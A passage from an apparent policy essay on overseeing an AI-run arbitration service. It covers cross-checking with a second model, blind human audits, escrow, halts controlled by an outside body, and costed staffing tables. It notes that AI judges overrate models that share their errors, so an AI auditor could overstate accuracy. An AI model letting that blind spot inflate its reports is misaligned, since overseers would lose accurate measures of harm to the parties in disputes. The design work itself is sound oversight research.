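All this makes a second model a poor final judge, but it can still be useful for choosing which files people read. Suppose two models each get 3% of the 2,000 weekly disputes wrong, and each dispute has only two possible results. The share that both get wrong is

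p² + r × p × (1 − p), with p = 0.03

The table shows how many of the first model's 60 errors would come to light because the second model disagreed.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Wrong drafts where they disagree | Correct drafts where they disagree | Wrong drafts that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58 | 58 | 2 |
| 0.34 | 38 | 38 | 22 |
| 0.53 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| 0.77 | 13 | 13 | 47 |

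At a correlation of 0.34, if the operator followed the second model whenever the two disagreed, it would correct 38 awards and spoil another 38. A person who reads the files on which the models disagree can do better. There are only about 77 of them, and half contain an error, so the reviewer no longer has to stay alert through dozens of good drafts.

The correlations in the table come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to arbitration. Two models would also disagree more often in practice, because they can reasonably differ about what counts as a "reasonable time".

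A second model shouldn't replace the people who run the blind audit. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrates models weaker than itself because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An AI auditor could make the same error and overstate the service's accuracy.

### Protecting the money and finding similar cases

Holding the disputed money in escrow until the appeal deadline passes costs most winners little. At 8% annual interest, a 30-day hold on a $200 award costs the winner about $1.30. A winner who needs the $200 for rent loses more, so the service should pay at once if the loser accepts the result. With the weekly audit that takes a second sample when the first looks bad, the operator would discover the late-delivery fault within four weeks about 98% of the time, before it had paid out most of the wrong awards. No trial has tested this in arbitration, but Michigan's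 refunds, which came years late, illustrate what can happen without it.

Publishing reversals would let outsiders notice patterns that individual parties can't see. The service could publish how many awards it issued in each type of dispute, how many the losing party appealed and how many it changed. Raw counts are safer than an accuracy rate, which the veterans board kept high by recording few errors. The Dutch court's public rulings showed that publication isn't enough by itself. Some operators will also worry that a high reversal rate looks bad even when it reflects a generous appeal process.

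Reopening similar cases helps people who never appealed. Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings, which reversed about 44,000 of them, is the best evidence that this can work at scale. Suppose the late-delivery fault ran for five weeks and produced 400 wrong awards out of 1,000. Appeals would correct about 38. If the operator instead ran the repaired model on all 1,000 cases, the new results would differ from the originals in about 400, and people could check those in about 200 hours.

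One reversal isn't a good reason to reopen everything. As with a halt, two or three reversals for the same reason within a month could trigger an extra audit. The operator would reopen similar cases only if the audit confirmed a fault.

Under arbitration law, an arbitrator's authority usually ends with the final award, so the parties would have to agree in advance that the service may reopen a case. It also seems unfair to take money back from a winner who did nothing wrong and has already spent it. The operator could instead compensate the losers itself, which would cost $80,000 for 400 awards of $200 and give it a strong reason to find faults early.

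### Who should control the halt?

An operator that earns a fee for each case loses money whenever it halts the service. A body whose budget does not depend on the number of cases decided should therefore also be able to halt it.

Dutch municipal ombudsmen are a partial model for reliable review. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) explain that the city council appoints the ombudsmen and receives their reports, and the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. The researchers asked eight people, including ombudsmen, city staff and members of civil society groups, to map a system that helps decide who gets welfare. The participants identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study is small and didn't test whether the ombudsmen could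 halt a system.

An independent outside body may still depend on the operator for information, as Australia's Ombudsman did during Robodebt. If it gains nothing from the service, it also has little reason to restart it, even while parties are waiting for their money. A sensible compromise is to halt the service automatically at thresholds the outside body has approved in advance, and to require that body to decide on a restart within, say, ten days.

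### A design for 2,000 disputes a week

The service from the first section could combine the most promising of these changes. One model drafts an award in every case. A second model from another company decides the same case without seeing the draft. If the results match, the service issues the award. If they differ, a person gets an hour to decide the case, can phone the parties, and records a result before seeing either model's answer.

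Suppose these people are right 90% of the time, which is optimistic for the harder cases.

| Check before release | Hours a week | Wrong awards left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| A person reviews every draft | 1,000 | 37 |
| A person decides where the models disagree, correlation 0.34 | 77 | 29 |
| A person decides where the models disagree, correlation 0.77 | 27 | 49 |

If the reviewers were right only 70% of the time, there would be 45 wrong awards instead of 29. But the design could still work with the better model from the earlier comparison, which gets 0.3% of cases wrong. If the second model is equally good and the correlation stays at 0.34, their decisions differ on about 8 files a week, and the number of wrong awards falls from 6 to 3. When people reviewed every draft from the better model, wrong awards rose to 23.

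The blind audit takes about 52 hours a week, at an hour a case, and measures the errors that both models make. In a normal year the auditors would find about 80 errors, enough to estimate how many the second model also makes. Planted errors take another 10 hours a week and test whether people stick to a correct decision after seeing the machine's wrong one.

Reviewing the appeals takes about 125 hours. At the earlier rates, 3 or 4 of the 29 wronged parties would appeal, along with about 59 people who lost fairly. If reviewers uphold 80% of the justified appeals and 10% of the others, they correct about 3 awards and wrongly reverse about 6. Before an award is reversed, a second reviewer should therefore decide the appeal without knowing what the first decided.

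If an update causes the late-delivery fault, the second model probably won't have it. Disagreements over late delivery would jump from about 8 a week to about 80, and an immediate audit of 20 claims could lead to a halt on that type of claim within a day or two. If both models share the fault, reviewers would have to find it through the weekly random audit, but most of the money would still be in escrow by then.

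After the halt, people would decide the late-delivery claims while engineers repaired the model. Once the model had passed the restart test and the outside body had agreed, the service could restart with 50 claims a week, as HMRC did. It could also run the repaired model on every late-delivery award made since the update.

Altogether the design takes about 264 hours of human work a week. At $50 an hour, that is just under $7 a dispute, compared with about $28 if people reviewed every draft and heard the same appeals. A $7 cost is probably reasonable for a $200 dispute, but it is about a sixth of a $40 refund, and some marketplaces would rather refund the buyer.
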